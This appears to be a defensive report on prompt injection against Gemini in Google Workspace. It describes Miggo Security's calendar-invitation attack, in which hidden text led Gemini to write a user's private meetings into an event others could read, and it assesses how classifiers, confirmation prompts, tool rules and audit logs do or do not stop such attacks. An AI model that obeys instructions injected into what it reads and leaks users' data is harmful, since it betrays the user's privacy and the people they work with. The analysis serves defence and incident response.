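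Google has announced similar filters for other products. Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, describes a series of classifiers for Studio, where users build automated workflows. One check compares the prompt, the context and the output, and stops the workflow if retrieved content has diverted it from its task. In Google Cloud, the Model Armor service screens requests that pass through the Agent Gateway, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Neither announcement establishes what protects the Gmail panel.

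### Instructions that read like ordinary requests

Miggo Security attributes the success of its calendar attack to the ordinary wording of the invitation. Filters against older attacks, such as SQL injection, can search for suspicious strings of code, but Miggo's text contained none. A request like "Summarize my meetings" is legitimate when the user types it, and becomes an attack only when an outsider puts it in an invitation and Gemini follows it.

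A classifier that receives only the words cannot tell these cases apart. Telling it that the text came from an outsider would help, but people send each other requests all the time. Maria's manager might email her to ask for a summary of last week's client calls and an hour to discuss them on Friday, and Maria might want Gemini to handle both. The classifier would have to determine whether the manager was addressing Maria or Gemini, and whether Maria wanted Gemini to act. If it flagged every email that asked for something, it would block much of her normal work.

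One of DeepMind's experiments supports Miggo's point. DeepMind tested a filter that measures how improbable a piece of text is, set to flag 1% of harmless emails. On Gemini 1.5, it caught roughly 70% of the attacks that contained meaningless strings, but none of those written in normal language. The filter was much simpler than a trained classifier, so the result shows only that odd wording is an unreliable sign of an attack.

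Miggo's explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers know that Google had a detection model and that their attack worked, but they don't report whether the model scanned the event description. If they ran the test in July 2025, as the date in the invitation suggests, Google had said only a month earlier that it was still rolling out its classifiers, and had named emails and files as examples of what they would scan. The classifier may have classified the text as harmless, or it may never have received it. Google could fix a gap in coverage by scanning more content, but misclassification would be much harder to fix.

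Comparing the user's request with Gemini's action might have worked better in this case, because the user asked only whether a day was free and Gemini created an event. The mismatch would have been less obvious if the user had asked Gemini to schedule a meeting.

### The case for many imperfect layers

Google combines defences so that an attack that gets past one may fail at another. DeepMind found some support for this approach in its calendar test. Adding the strict reminder to the hardened Gemini 2.5 reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 95% to 6%. With the same reminder, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was 11%.

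The benefit of several layers depends on whether they miss different attacks. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three when their failures are unrelated, but one in ten does when they all miss the same attacks. Some overlap is likely, because classifiers, reminders and hardening all depend on a model recognising that text is an instruction it shouldn't follow. An ordinary-sounding request can be hard for all of them to catch.

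DeepMind's researchers also suspect that the reminder and the classifiers may not work as well when an attack takes several steps instead of a single tool call.

Google's specialists differ in how much they expect from filters. The summary of Lidzborski's *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (2026) describes reactive filtering as "fundamentally futile". His proposed design still includes filters and reminders, but it relies more on code outside the model that restricts what Gemini can do. Gavish, writing a month after that talk, emphasizes continual retraining more, though he also includes fixed rules and says that prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

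The two views are compatible, because filters can remove many of the cruder attacks even if they cannot be the last line of defence. Google's case for using several layers is therefore sound, but without published success rates, customers cannot tell whether one attack in twenty still gets through or one in a million.

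## Confirmation prompts and fixed rules on Gemini's actions

Even if an injected instruction gets past the classifiers and Gemini tries to follow it, nothing in the account changes until Gemini carries out a tool call. Before that happens, Google can ask the user to confirm, apply a fixed rule, or have another model judge the proposed action. These defences can work even when the injected text reads like an ordinary request, because they don't have to find it in the email or invitation.

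### How a confirmation prompt works

Suppose Maria asks the Gmail side panel to arrange a budget meeting with Ben. With user confirmation, the request runs roughly like this:

1. Gemini issues a tool call to create an event. The call contains the title, time, guests and description.
2. Software outside the model holds the call and checks whether this kind of action needs approval.
3. If it does, Maria sees the proposed event on a card.
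4. She corrects, approves or refuses it.
5. Calendar creates the event only if she approves.

Step 2 is partly an inference, because Google has described what the user sees but not the software behind it. The inference fits with Gavish, who counts user confirmation among Google's deterministic defences. Confirmation would also be of little use if the model controlled when the prompt appeared, because an injected instruction could tell the model to skip it.

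In June 2025, Google described the system using the example of a user who asks the Gemini app to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini finds three, shows their details and asks the user to confirm. Google called the system "contextual" and wrote that a risky operation such as deleting an event "may" trigger a request, so Gemini might delete some events without asking. Google did not mention creating events.

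The confirmation prompt appears only before actions that change something in the account. Gemini can still read every event on Maria's calendar without her confirmation and show her a false password warning like the one Martin and Yeung produced in 2024.

### Rules on which tool calls may follow which

Gavish says the settings in Google's central policy engine cover "baseline tool calls", web addresses and tool chaining. He doesn't define "baseline tool calls", but this setting probably determines which calls Gemini may make at all. Tool chaining means using several tools in a row, and a rule on it can allow, block or hold a call depending on what came before.

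Google doesn't publish the rules, but a hypothetical set for Maria's account could look like this:

- After listing her events, Gemini may answer her question.
- After reading an event that an outsider wrote, Gemini may create a new event only if Maria approves.
- After reading an email from a stranger, Gemini may not send mail to an address that Maria has never used.

Fixed rules give the same result however the attacker words the instruction. An attacker can keep rewording an invitation to try to get past a classifier, but rewording doesn't help against a rule that blocks Gemini from creating an event after it reads one from an outsider.

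However, legitimate requests can require the same sequence of calls. When a user asks Gemini to read Alice's email about a weekend trip and add the trip to the calendar, Gemini reads text that someone else wrote and then creates an event. A rule based only on the order of the calls would treat this request like an attack. Google could block both, which would break a feature it advertises, or ask the user to confirm both.

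A rule can work better if it also depends on what the call contains. For example, it could let Gemini add Alice's trip as a private event without guests, but require approval for riskier events, such as those that have guests or that colleagues can read. The user would then see fewer prompts.

In one of the 2025 experiments, Gemini deleted an event after reading a malicious title. The tools for reading and deleting events both belonged to the Calendar agent, so a rule about passing from one service to another would not have stopped the deletion. In several other experiments, Gemini acted only after the user's next message. A rule therefore has to take account of everything the model has read in the session. Google doesn't disclose whether its rules do this.

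### The Action Safety Agent

A fixed list of risky actions is hard to write for an assistant that can use any website. In November 2026, Google described the Action Safety Agent, a more flexible control for the agent in the Gemini app. It sits between the planner, which proposes actions, and the web and app tools that carry them out.

It blocks abusive uses, such as spam and bulk purchasing, at the start of a task. Just before Gemini changes something on a website or in a connected tool, it compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the proposed action. If the action has a "real-world impact", it pauses and asks the user to confirm.

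In the example of the surprise electricity bill, Gemini can search old statements, compare tariffs and draft a message to the supplier without interrupting the user. Google intends the check to apply even when the user has chosen "Always allow" for a tool or site. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes one such permission, with the options "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". Without a separate check, choosing "Always allow" once could approve an attacker's action months later.

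Google doesn't define "high-impact" or list the actions that count. Judging by its other descriptions of its agents, purchases and sending email almost certainly do. Creating a calendar event without guests is much less obviously high-impact, because it costs nothing, sends no invitations and is easy to undo, but the January leak used this kind of event. To judge the event's impact correctly, the Action Safety Agent would have to detect that its description contains private information and that other people can read it.

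A related control, Policy Guardian, checks the commands and scripts that Gemini runs on its cloud computer. Fixed rules let routine commands through quickly, and a language model evaluates the doubtful ones. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user about it, or have the planner find a safer way without prompting the user.

Before launch, Google's own testers hid injected instructions in documents, emails and web pages and tried to get past the confirmation prompts. Google reports that they found "real gaps" and that it used the findings to strengthen the defences. It does not report how often the attacks succeeded before or after these changes, so it is unclear how often the Action Safety Agent fails to ask for confirmation.

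### Checking a tool call against the user's request

Google Cloud offers a stricter version of the same idea in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where companies build and run their own agents. It checks each tool call against what the user asked for and, if the two don't match, blocks the call without asking the user. The design comes from Eugene Bagdasarian, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, and his collaborator Lillian Tsai, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

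Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a gateway that intercepts each tool call the agent's model proposes before the call runs. The gateway passes the call to a policy engine, along with the chat history and any rules the company has written in plain English. (This engine is separate from the one Gavish describes for Workspace.) A language model then checks whether the call fits the user's request and obeys the company's rules. If the call fails either test, the engine removes it and returns a message explaining the refusal.

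Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) gives the example of a finance team's agent that reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The policy engine blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it.

The check should also work well against the delayed attacks of 2025, because almost any write action is unwarranted when the user has only said thanks.

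The check works less well when the user's request is vague. Google Cloud describes a user, Jordan, who tells an agent to go through new email every morning and "process what you can". One email contains an injected instruction to forward all incoming mail to an outside address. Google Cloud presents this as the kind of attack the check should prevent, and a good check probably would. But Jordan's request is so broad that a smaller injected instruction, such as forwarding one invoice to a supplier, could pass as part of the job.

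The judge may also be given the attacker's text. The similar classifier that DeepMind tested received only the user's request and the proposed response. Google Cloud's engine also receives the chat history, and Google doesn't specify in its documentation whether this includes the emails and files that the agent has retrieved. If it does, an outsider could try to manipulate the judge as well as the agent.

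The feature was still in preview in late November 2026, and the Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warned that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them, as Help Net Security reported. She recommended trying "dry run" mode first, in which the engine records its verdicts but blocks nothing. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the check covers only agents that a company connected to the gateway when deploying them, so an existing agent without that connection must be redeployed. The engine can't check answers that the model streams, or sends piece by piece as it produces them. The comparison with the user's request is on by default, but the company can turn it off.

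Google Cloud doesn't mention the Workspace side panel or the Gemini app among the agents that this engine checks, so Maria's question to the Gmail panel probably never reaches the engine.

### Which mail and calendar actions need approval

Google has no single list of the actions that require approval. The table combines Google's descriptions of each product with news reports of the rules it announced in November 2026 for other companies' agents.

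| Product and date of the description | Sending email | Creating an event | What is not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side panels in Workspace apps, September 2026 | Approval on a preview card | Approval on a preview card for scheduling meetings | Whether an event without guests counts; changing and deleting events |
| Gemini app, March and August 2026 | Not among the listed abilities | "Undo" afterwards; no approval step described | Whether the app asks first |
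| Gemini Agent, May 2026 | Approval | Approval | Which smaller changes to events count |
| Gemini Spark, August 2026 | Approval | Not named | Whether a new event counts as "modifying your data"; replies to invitations |
| Gemini Enterprise assistant, August 2026 | User checks a draft and clicks "Send" | User checks a draft and clicks "Send" | Updating and deleting events; forwarding mail; creating filters |
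| Other companies' agents, November 2026 | Approval, at least for mail to outsiders | Not named | Invitations sent to outsiders |

Google says the side panel's rule covers "external communication or calendar commitments". That probably includes every new event, although an event that only holds a note isn't a commitment in the usual sense.

The biggest gap is in the Gemini app. According to the March help page, users can select "Undo" in a "confirmation notification", which here means a message that Gemini has already acted. Neither that page nor Google's August description of the app's Workspace connection mentions approval beforehand. The app may still prompt for it, since help pages often leave out steps that users will see for themselves, but customers can't rely on that.

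Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* is the only help page for the app's agents that lists "scheduling events" among the actions needing confirmation. Gemini Agent was an experimental feature for personal accounts in the United States. Three months later, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* gave almost the same list without that item. Google may have dropped the requirement for Spark or just shortened the text. The difference matters because Spark can schedule, move and cancel events and answer invitations. Google explicitly says that Spark needs no confirmation for bulk changes to private to-do lists.

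Every product in the table that Google describes as able to send mail needs approval before doing so in ordinary use. When Google launched Spark in May, it promised the agent would ask before "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails", according to CBS News' *Why Google's Gemini Spark AI agent could be a game changer*.

The November rules apply to agents that other companies connect to Workspace. Google will require these agents to use its new interfaces from February 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* reports Google's explanation that the old interfaces were made for apps "where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". An OAuth token lets an app use someone's account. Gemini's own requests also get through the access controls because valid access is taken to mean that the user intended the request.

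According to Help Net Security, the actions that the new interfaces hold for approval include sending email, changing who can open a Drive file and making bulk edits. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) describes approval for mail sent outside the company, under a policy that the administrator sets. If mail between colleagues needs no approval, the policy would stop a leak to Dmitri but not one to Ben.

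### Google's statements of June 2025 and January 2026

In its June 2025 statement on the invitation study, Google wrote that it had added "enhanced user confirmations for sensitive actions". Seven months later, Miggo Security described an attack in which Gemini created an event without any direct user interaction. This suggests that no confirmation prompt appeared, since approving one would be direct interaction. That same month, Google reportedly told the technology news site BleepingComputer that Gemini asks the user before it creates an event.

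Both accounts can be true because they probably refer to different times. The date in Miggo's injected instruction suggests a test around July 2025, while Google was describing Gemini in January 2026. Miggo may not have seen a confirmation prompt because Google had not yet introduced it for new events, because it existed in some products but not the one Miggo tested, or because it failed to appear.

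Google was already using confirmation prompts before January. Its June 2025 announcement mentioned them, and Google Cloud's *Add Google Calendar and Gmail actions* shows that Agentspace, the forerunner of Gemini Enterprise, was asking users to confirm outgoing email by July 2025. Agentspace could also create calendar events by then, so the researchers could have tested it rather than the side panel or the Gemini app. However, their description of an assistant for Google Calendar fits Agentspace less well than the other two.

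Google may well have added the confirmation prompt for new events later. Its only example in June 2025 was deletion, which looks more dangerous than adding an event. Nassi and colleagues had also rated adding events a medium risk with negligible effect on privacy, so Google had little reason to treat it as sensitive.

Other Google features from this period also notified users of a new event only after creating it. Suitebriar's *Quickly add events to Google Calendar based on your emails*, a copy of a Google announcement, describes an "Add to calendar" button in Gmail that opens the side panel to confirm that Gemini has added the event. This is reasonable because the click already shows what the user wants, but it also shows that Google did not require a preview for every event Gemini created.

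Google therefore most likely had confirmation prompts when Miggo ran its test but did not yet use them for new events in the product Miggo attacked. It is less likely that a prompt existed there and failed, though Google's word "contextual" allows for it. Google could settle the question by giving the date it added prompts to each product.

It is also unclear how widely the January statement applied. Two months later, Google's help page for the Gemini app still described only the "Undo" option for new events. Either the page was incomplete, or the prompt existed in the side panel but not in the app.

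### The January leak against each control

In Miggo's attack, these controls would all act when Gemini tries to create the new event, except "Undo", which works only afterwards. None of them would stop the invitation from reaching the calendar, or stop Gemini from reading the day's meetings, which it has to do to answer the user's question.

| Control | Effect on the attack | What it depends on |
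|---|---|---|
| Preview card in the side panel | Holds the event until the user decides | The user noticing the summary and refusing |
| Rule on tool sequences | Blocks the event or asks the user | Google having a rule for creating an event after reading an outsider's |
| Action Safety Agent | Could pause and ask the user | Whether an event without guests counts as high-impact, and whether the check runs in this product |
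| Google Cloud's intent check | Blocks the event, since the user asked only about free time | The judge's verdict, and a company agent with the check turned on |
| "Undo" | Removes the event afterwards | The user noticing before anyone reads it |

The rule on web addresses is missing from the table because the attack didn't use one.

The preview card is the only control in the table that Google, as of late 2026, has documented for the side panel and described as covering meetings. If the card works as Google says, the attack can no longer happen without the user seeing something. When Maria asks whether she is free on Saturday, she gets a proposal to create an event instead of a plain answer, which is strange enough to make many people look more closely.

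Whether these defenses catch the attack depends heavily on the trigger question. If Maria had asked Gemini to book a dentist's appointment on Saturday, she would expect a confirmation card, and the injected instruction would only have to add the summary to the description of an event she wanted anyway. The order of the tool calls would look normal and the event would match her request in the intent check, so only the description would reveal the attack.

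The attacker's text and the private meeting details stay in Gemini's context even after the user refuses the event, so Gemini could propose the same event again later in the same chat.

### What the prompt has to show

A card that shows only a title and a time would give Maria little chance of noticing the leak, because Miggo's attack used an inconspicuous title. She needs to see three details:

- **The full description.** This is where Gemini puts the private information. If the card shows only the beginning of a long description, the rest can go unnoticed.
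- **The guests.** In Miggo's attack there was probably no added guest, but a stranger's address is the clearest warning sign if there is one. It would show Maria that Dmitri was about to receive her meetings.
- **Who else can read the event.** Ben needs no invitation, because Maria has already given him access to event details.

The last of these is the hardest to display well. Calendar labels the usual setting "Default visibility", which means nothing to a user who doesn't remember how she shares her calendar. A card with the text "Ben and four other people can read this description" would be much more informative. Calendar already has the sharing settings needed to work this out.

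According to Google, the draft event in Gemini Enterprise shows the attendees, title, start time, duration, time zone and description. It therefore meets the first two requirements, at least if the whole description is shown, but the listed fields don't include the event's visibility setting. Maria could read that the event contained details of her appointment with the lawyer, but she couldn't tell from those fields that Ben could read it too. Google hasn't listed the fields on the side panel's card, and says only that users can review, edit and confirm the action.

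The software should also fill the card directly from the tool call. If Gemini described the event in its own words, it could be misled into leaving out the summary, and Maria would approve an event different from the one Calendar saved.

### Whether users will read the prompts

The main objection to confirmation prompts is that users get used to them. A user who sees ten prompts every working day approves about 2,500 a year. If all of them have been harmless, she has little reason to read the next one before approving it, though it may be the attack. Google publishes no figures on how many users refuse a malicious action when Gemini prompts them to confirm it.

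Some features make careless approval easier. Gemini Agent offered a "Confirm all" button that approved a whole plan at once. Spark can run tasks on a schedule, and Google warns that offline users may be unable to stop an unintended action. A prompt protects them only if the task waits for an answer, and Google says merely that "some tasks" may need confirmation.

Google limits how often Gemini asks for confirmation. Its November 2026 description says Gemini "shouldn't interrupt you during routine research", and the Action Safety Agent reserves prompts for actions with serious effects. This should make each prompt more noticeable. However, whether a prompt appears depends on a model's classification of the action, so if the model misjudges an event that looks harmless, the user isn't asked. A fixed rule could guarantee a prompt in such cases, but it would also trigger prompts for many ordinary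 events.

More prompts also make Gemini less useful. Someone who has to read and approve every line of a simple appointment could have typed it into Calendar in about the same time. Blocking without a prompt avoids this but can stop legitimate work, so Google Cloud recommends that companies do a trial run of its intent check before enforcing it. Each check also uses tokens. In Google Cloud's sample log, judging a single refund used 1,859.

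"Undo" is more convenient, because the user has to act only when something has gone wrong. It suits visible mistakes, such as a meeting on the wrong day. It is much weaker against a leak, because deleting the event doesn't help once Ben has read it, and Gemini can't recall email that Calendar has sent to guests. Google also warns that the app can't undo an event created while Gemini Live, its voice mode, is running in the background. In Spark, the user has to follow a link and reverse the change by hand.

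The notification that comes with "Undo" may be more useful than the button itself. In Miggo's attack, the user saw only Gemini's reply that the time was free. If the software always showed a link to any event Gemini had just created, the user would at least know the event existed.

Fixed rules are better where users would lose little. Few people who ask whether they are free on Saturday want Gemini to write a summary of their other meetings where colleagues can read it, so Google could block that without asking the user. Confirmation prompts make more sense for actions that are sometimes right and sometimes dangerous, such as inviting a new guest or emailing a document to a new address, because only the user knows whether the new person should receive the invitation or document.

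## What administrators and users can change and check

Confirmation prompts help only if they appear and the user reads them. A company can also limit in advance what Gemini may read, and check its logs afterward. Most of these settings are in the Admin console, the website where administrators manage a Workspace account. In May 2026, Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) introduced an "AI control center" that shows the security settings for AI in one place.

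### Turning Gemini off or limiting its data

No single switch that an administrator can enforce covers every Gemini product:

| Setting | Step of a leak it interrupts | What users lose | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini features in one service, such as Gmail | The trigger question, because that service no longer has a Gemini panel | Summaries, drafting and questions in that service | Gemini in other services can still read the data |
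| Calendar or Gmail as a source for Workspace Intelligence | Gemini's search for events or emails, both the outsider's and the private ones | Calendar: probably schedule questions and event creation. Gmail: possibly AI Overviews in search and AI Inbox | Content the user has open or refers to; the Gemini app |
| Workspace apps in the Gemini app | The app's reading of mail, events and files, and its write actions there | Finding emails and adding events or tasks from a chat | The side panels |
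| The Gemini app as a whole | Every step in the app | The chatbot | The side panels |
| Smart features in Google Workspace | Reading by both the side panels and the Gemini app | Gemini in Workspace, personalised search, and flights or bookings from Gmail in Calendar | Users can turn the features back on |

According to Google, turning Gemini off for Drive with the first setting does not stop a user in Gmail from asking Gemini about a Drive file. So turning Gemini off in Calendar would have done little to prevent the January leak if the user had asked about Saturday from Gmail. Google also limits this setting to its Enterprise Standard and Plus editions and some education plans. When Google began to include Gemini in the price of Workspace, 9to5Google reported that some administrators could not find any way to turn it off.

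Business editions do have the second setting, which Google announced in April 2026 in *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls*. Workspace Intelligence is the system that searches a user's mail, calendar, files and chats for Gemini. If an administrator turns Calendar off as a source, Gemini "might not be able to read calendars or schedule events" from other Workspace services, according to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*. In the side panel, this would probably have blocked three steps of the January attack: loading the invitation, summarising the meetings and creating the event. Because Google says only "might", an administrator should test the setting by asking the Gmail panel about a dummy event, after waiting the 48 hours a change can take to apply.

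Turning Gmail off as a source protects less, because Gemini can still read an email that the user has open, including one with an injected instruction. But it should no longer search the mailbox for other messages that an attacker could steal.

Administrators can use a separate setting to disconnect the Gemini app from Workspace for a department or group while leaving the chatbot on, but earlier chats stay available with the data Gemini needed for those answers (Google). Turning off conversation history also disconnects the app from Workspace, according to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, but the company then loses a record it would want after a leak.

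An individual who doesn't want Gemini in their mailbox can turn off "Smart features in Google Workspace". The setting is a poor way for a company to control access because administrators can set only a default, which users can override. Smart features are off by default for organisations based in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, and on by default elsewhere. A separate setting for Gmail, Chat and Meet controls suggested text and the sorting of mail into categories.

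### Data-loss rules

Data-loss rules scan content for material the company considers sensitive, then log it or block the action. Some can also warn the user. Administrators can apply these rules to what Gemini reads and to what users save or send.

Administrators can set rules that keep Gemini from using Drive files and, in a beta version, emails and Chat messages. For instance, a company could block Gemini from using any email that contains a social security number, even when staff ask about it. However, Google doesn't list Calendar among the sources these rules cover, so they can't keep Maria's private events from Gemini. The rules also don't apply to Gemini Enterprise.

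Rules for Calendar became generally available on 3 June 2026. They scan an event's title, description and location when someone saves it, but an administrator has to create them first (Google, 2026). The scanned fields include the one that held the summary in the January leak. Google doesn't mention events created by Gemini, but the rules also block changes made through phone apps and other software, so they probably apply to Gemini's events.

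Deciding what a rule should look for is harder. Google's *About DLP for Calendar* lists detectors for data such as card numbers, as well as word lists and text patterns. A summary of Maria's three meetings contains no card number, so a card number detector would miss it. Her company could put "lawyer" on a word list, but the rule would then also flag the private appointment when she first saved it, because the listed conditions apply to the text, not to who can read it. A secret project's code name would be a better search term, but it would still flag legitimate project meetings. Which rules apply also depends on who owns the event, so her company's rules wouldn't normally scan an invitation from Dmitri.

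A rule can cover emails that users send or receive, according to Google's *Create data protection rules*. Google confirms that existing rules apply to text Gemini writes once it is inserted into an email or document. Such a rule could stop an outgoing passport number but would probably miss a summary of meetings. It would also sometimes block legitimate messages.

Client-side encryption is a stronger option for a few very sensitive items, because Google's systems, including Gemini, can't read the encrypted content. The user therefore loses Gemini's help with it. Calendar supports encrypted events, but a company should check which parts of an event are encrypted, since a title alone can reveal a medical appointment.

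### What the logs record

Administrators can search separate logs for Calendar, Gmail and Gemini. The table draws on Google's *Calendar log events*, *Gmail log events* and *Gemini for Workspace log events*.

| Log | Useful fields | Not among the listed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Account that acted, time, event ID, title, visibility, added guests, "By an agent", "User approved" | Who opened an event; which events Gemini read |
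| Gmail | Sender, recipient, subject, message ID, application that acted, "By an agent" | The question that led Gemini to read or send a message |
| Gemini | Account, time, type of action, application, feature, device | The user's question, Gemini's answer, the ID of any event it created |

These logs don't reliably distinguish an event created by Gemini from one created by the user. The "By an agent" field seems meant to show this, but the accompanying details so far cover only automated workflows in Workspace Studio. Google says it will support other agents later, but doesn't explain whether the side panel or the Gemini app counts as an agent. If the field reads "False", Maria may have typed the event herself, or Gemini may have created it without the log recording that. The log also records whether a request came from the web, a phone or other software, but none of the values in Google's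 *Calendar Audit Activity Events* names Gemini.

The Gemini log gives better, though indirect, evidence. Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* lists the actions "add_to_calendar" and "user_confirmed_tools_operation" but doesn't explain either. If one of them appears under Maria's account at almost the same time as the new event, Gemini probably created the event. Calendar isn't among the applications listed in this log, so the investigator should look under Gmail or the Gemini app.

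Administrators can trace an injected instruction more easily in an email than in an invitation. Since 2025, the Gmail log has recorded each message that Gemini accesses for a user, according to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025). The Drive log has done the same for files since June 2024 (Google, 2024). Google lists no equivalent entry for Calendar events.

Google keeps all three logs for about six months, and administrators can't extend that period, according to Google's *Data retention and lag times*. When Miggo Security published its findings on 19 January 2026, a company could search back only to about 19 July 2025 unless it had exported older entries. New entries in the Calendar log can take a couple of hours to appear. Google warns that in rare cases it may not report an event, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened.

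### Investigating a suspected leak

Suppose Maria finds an event on Saturday that she doesn't remember creating, with Tuesday's meetings summarised in its description. She should tell her administrator and avoid asking Gemini about it, since that could load the outsider's text again. They can then proceed in this order:

1. They find the event in the log. The administrator searches the Calendar log for Maria's address and the likely dates, as in GRCC's *How to Verify the Creation Date of Google Calendar Events*, a college help page. The event's ID narrows the search. It is part of the web address for editing the event, and restoring a deleted event from Calendar's trash makes that address available again, according to Reclaim.ai's *Viewing calendar event logs in Google Workspace*. For a suspected email leak, they check Maria's Sent folder and the Gmail log for unfamiliar recipients. The Gmail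 log also records saved drafts and permanent deletions (Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery*).

2. They identify who could read it. For an email, these are the recipients. For an event, they check the guests, the visibility and Maria's sharing settings, which show that Ben had access to event details. The log won't show whether Ben opened the event, but it does track notification emails, so it may show that Calendar alerted him to it. After noting the original visibility, Maria can set the event to private. This hides it from Ben while keeping the evidence.

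3. They look for the outsider's text. Maria's Gemini history should contain the trigger question and the answer. Only she can see it, and the Gmail panel keeps its history separately from the Docs panel. If she asked about Saturday, they open Saturday's events in Calendar and read the descriptions. They also check which emails and files Gemini read just before it created the new event. Once they have the sender's address, the administrator can search for messages to other employees.

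4. They preserve the evidence. They copy both events in full, with organisers, guests and descriptions, and save the outsider's email, the chat and the log entries. The log may not contain the full description, so the event itself matters most. If the company uses Vault, Google's service for retaining data, they check that no rule will soon delete the originals. Vault can count a calendar event's retention period from the date the event ends, according to Google's *How retention works*.

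5. They remove the new event and the outsider's text. If the text came in an invitation, they delete both the calendar entry and the email, because Gemini could load either. In some editions, including Enterprise Standard and Plus, the administrator can delete the email from every affected mailbox. Before blocking the sender in Calendar, they should save that person's other events, because blocking removes those too, according to thenote.app's *Google Workspace Weekly Recap* (2026). Maria then starts a new chat, because the old one may still have the injected instruction in its context.

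6. They report the attack. Google asks users to report the email as phishing, a malicious file as abusive content, and an unsafe answer through Gemini's feedback form. The form includes Maria's question and Gemini's answer only if she ticks a box. She should reread both first, because they may contain the private details that leaked.

If a careful search doesn't show whether anyone read the summary, the company should assume that everyone with access did and tell the people whose meetings it described.

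### Where to start

A small organisation with a Business edition and no security staff should begin with measures that cost little and leave Gemini usable:

1. Share calendars internally as free/busy only, and add invitations automatically only from known senders. The first hides a new event's description from most colleagues, and the second keeps strangers' invitations off the calendar.
2. Disconnect the Gemini app from Workspace if few people use the connection. Google documents only "Undo" for events created there.
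3. Ask staff to read the preview and report any event or message they didn't request. They are more likely than an administrator to notice one.
4. Keep conversation history on, so that there is something to examine after an incident.

The Business editions don't include data-loss rules for Calendar. Those rules are a weak reason to upgrade, because they would miss most summaries of ordinary meetings.

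An organisation with sensitive calendars, such as a law firm or a hospital, should accept a larger loss of function:

1. Turn off Calendar as a Workspace Intelligence source, and disconnect the Gemini app from Workspace, for everyone with a sensitive calendar. Include their assistants, who may be able to read a director's private events. If the company uses Gemini Enterprise, it has to review that product's calendar connection separately. This comes first because it works however the attacker words the invitation.
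2. Restrict calendar sharing and invitations as above, and check for individual exceptions such as Ben's. An administrator's default doesn't remove access that an employee has already granted to a colleague.
3. Add data-loss rules for outgoing email and calendar events, in "Audit only" mode at first. The company can later block the terms that cause few false alarms.
4. Export the logs every month and stop users from deleting their side-panel conversations. This prevents no leak, but half a year may pass before a researcher publishes the attack that explains a strange event.
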